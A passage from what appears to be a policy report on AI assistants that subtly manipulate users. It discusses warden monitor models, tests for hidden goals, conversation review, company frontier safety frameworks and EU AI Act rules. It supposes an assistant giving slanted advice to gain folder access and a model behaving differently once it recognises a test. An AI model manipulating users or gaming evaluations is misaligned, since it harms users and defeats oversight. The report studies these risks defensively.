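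The coding task resembles the shared folder case. When the assistant asked for a person's entire home directory to build a simple website, the warden pointed out that the project didn't need it. It might also notice that solving one colleague's problem doesn't require giving four thousand people access. However, it also had instructions to stay silent when a request seemed routine and reasonable, as the folder advice did. It would see the conversation but not the folder's contents. If the same company had trained both models on the same users' ratings, the warden might favour the quick fix too.

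### Testing models and reviewing conversations

Before releasing a model, developers can also try to remove its tendency to steer people. El-Sayed and colleagues discuss instructing models not to manipulate, training classifiers to recognise manipulative text, and examining what happens inside the model. Google DeepMind (2026) tests models for manipulation using human participants, but its results suggest that an assistant could avoid manipulative language and still influence its users.

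A better test for an aim would be to rearrange the settings and see whether the advice changes to give the assistant more access. A developer could run this test thousands of times with simulated employees. But someone would first have to suspect that the model had a goal involving folder access, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently.

After release, developers can review real conversations. Anthropic's 2024 plan describes a small, cheap model that scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, with people handling cases that need judgement. Review would probably miss the folder conversation, because a reviewer would find a clear question, an accurate answer and a satisfied user. It is more promising for cases like the one Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges, in which the transcript would contain weeks of increasingly strange instructions.

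Those are also the conversations people most want to keep private. A system that looks for unhealthy influence has to process what users say about their illnesses, marriages and worst moments, and false alarms may lead an employee to read it. Automated review reduces how many people read these conversations, but the company still has to store or process the text. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running a warden on the user's own device, which would help with privacy but would prevent the developer from learning about patterns across users.

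### Company frameworks and EU rules

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which severe risks they assess and how they will address them. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher from outside the company thought it reasonable, partly because manipulation is hard to test for before release.

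OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists manipulation as one of four severe risks. OpenAI sets three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

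Google has gone further. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) set a critical threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this threshold but labels it exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for such models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. A separate threshold, for stealth and situational awareness, covers a model's own aims. A model that steered users for its own ends would fall partly under each.

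Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has no threshold for persuasion. It treats manipulation as something a misaligned model might do, and recommends that developers gather evidence that models in high-stakes settings do not tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. This recommendation is closer to the concern of this report than a misuse threshold would be. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which addresses legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation.

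The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. The 2023 draft quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues covered subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The final Act has nearly the same wording, and the ban has applied since February 2025. It applies whether distorting behaviour is the aim or only the effect. The folder advice would probably still fall outside the ban, because it gave a true reason and it would be hard to show that the omission was purposeful.

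A voluntary code of practice accompanies the EU AI Act and includes harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the code's safety chapter as one way for these providers to meet their obligations. According to its *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

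These documents mostly concern very large harms. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. That focus is sensible for a policy on catastrophes, but it leaves employers to deal with smaller harms, such as an exposed salary spreadsheet.

### Whether the checks are worth the trouble

Many people will object that checks like these waste more time than they save and treat adults as incapable of taking advice. The first objection is often right. Suppose that slanted advice leads 100 of the 10,000 employees who ask about sharing each month to open a folder they would have kept closed. If owners had to spend two minutes approving every sharing change, the checks would take 333 hours a month, or 3.3 hours for each bad change prevented, even if owners caught all 100. If they had to approve only company-wide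 access, the 1,100 requests would take about 37 hours, or 22 minutes for each bad change. The second rule could easily be worth the time, especially since it would also catch some ordinary mistakes.

The strength of the complaint about autonomy depends on whose interests are at stake. A company can require two signatures on a large payment without implying that its accountants are incapable, and the employee who opens the folder exposes her colleagues' salaries rather than her own information. But people also ask assistants for help with their diets, careers and relationships, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly seek persuasion from coaches and weight-loss programmes. An adult who wants a chatbot to talk them into exercising shouldn't need anyone's approval. A warden they can switch off would be easier to justify, though its false alarms could still lead some people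 to abandon good decisions.
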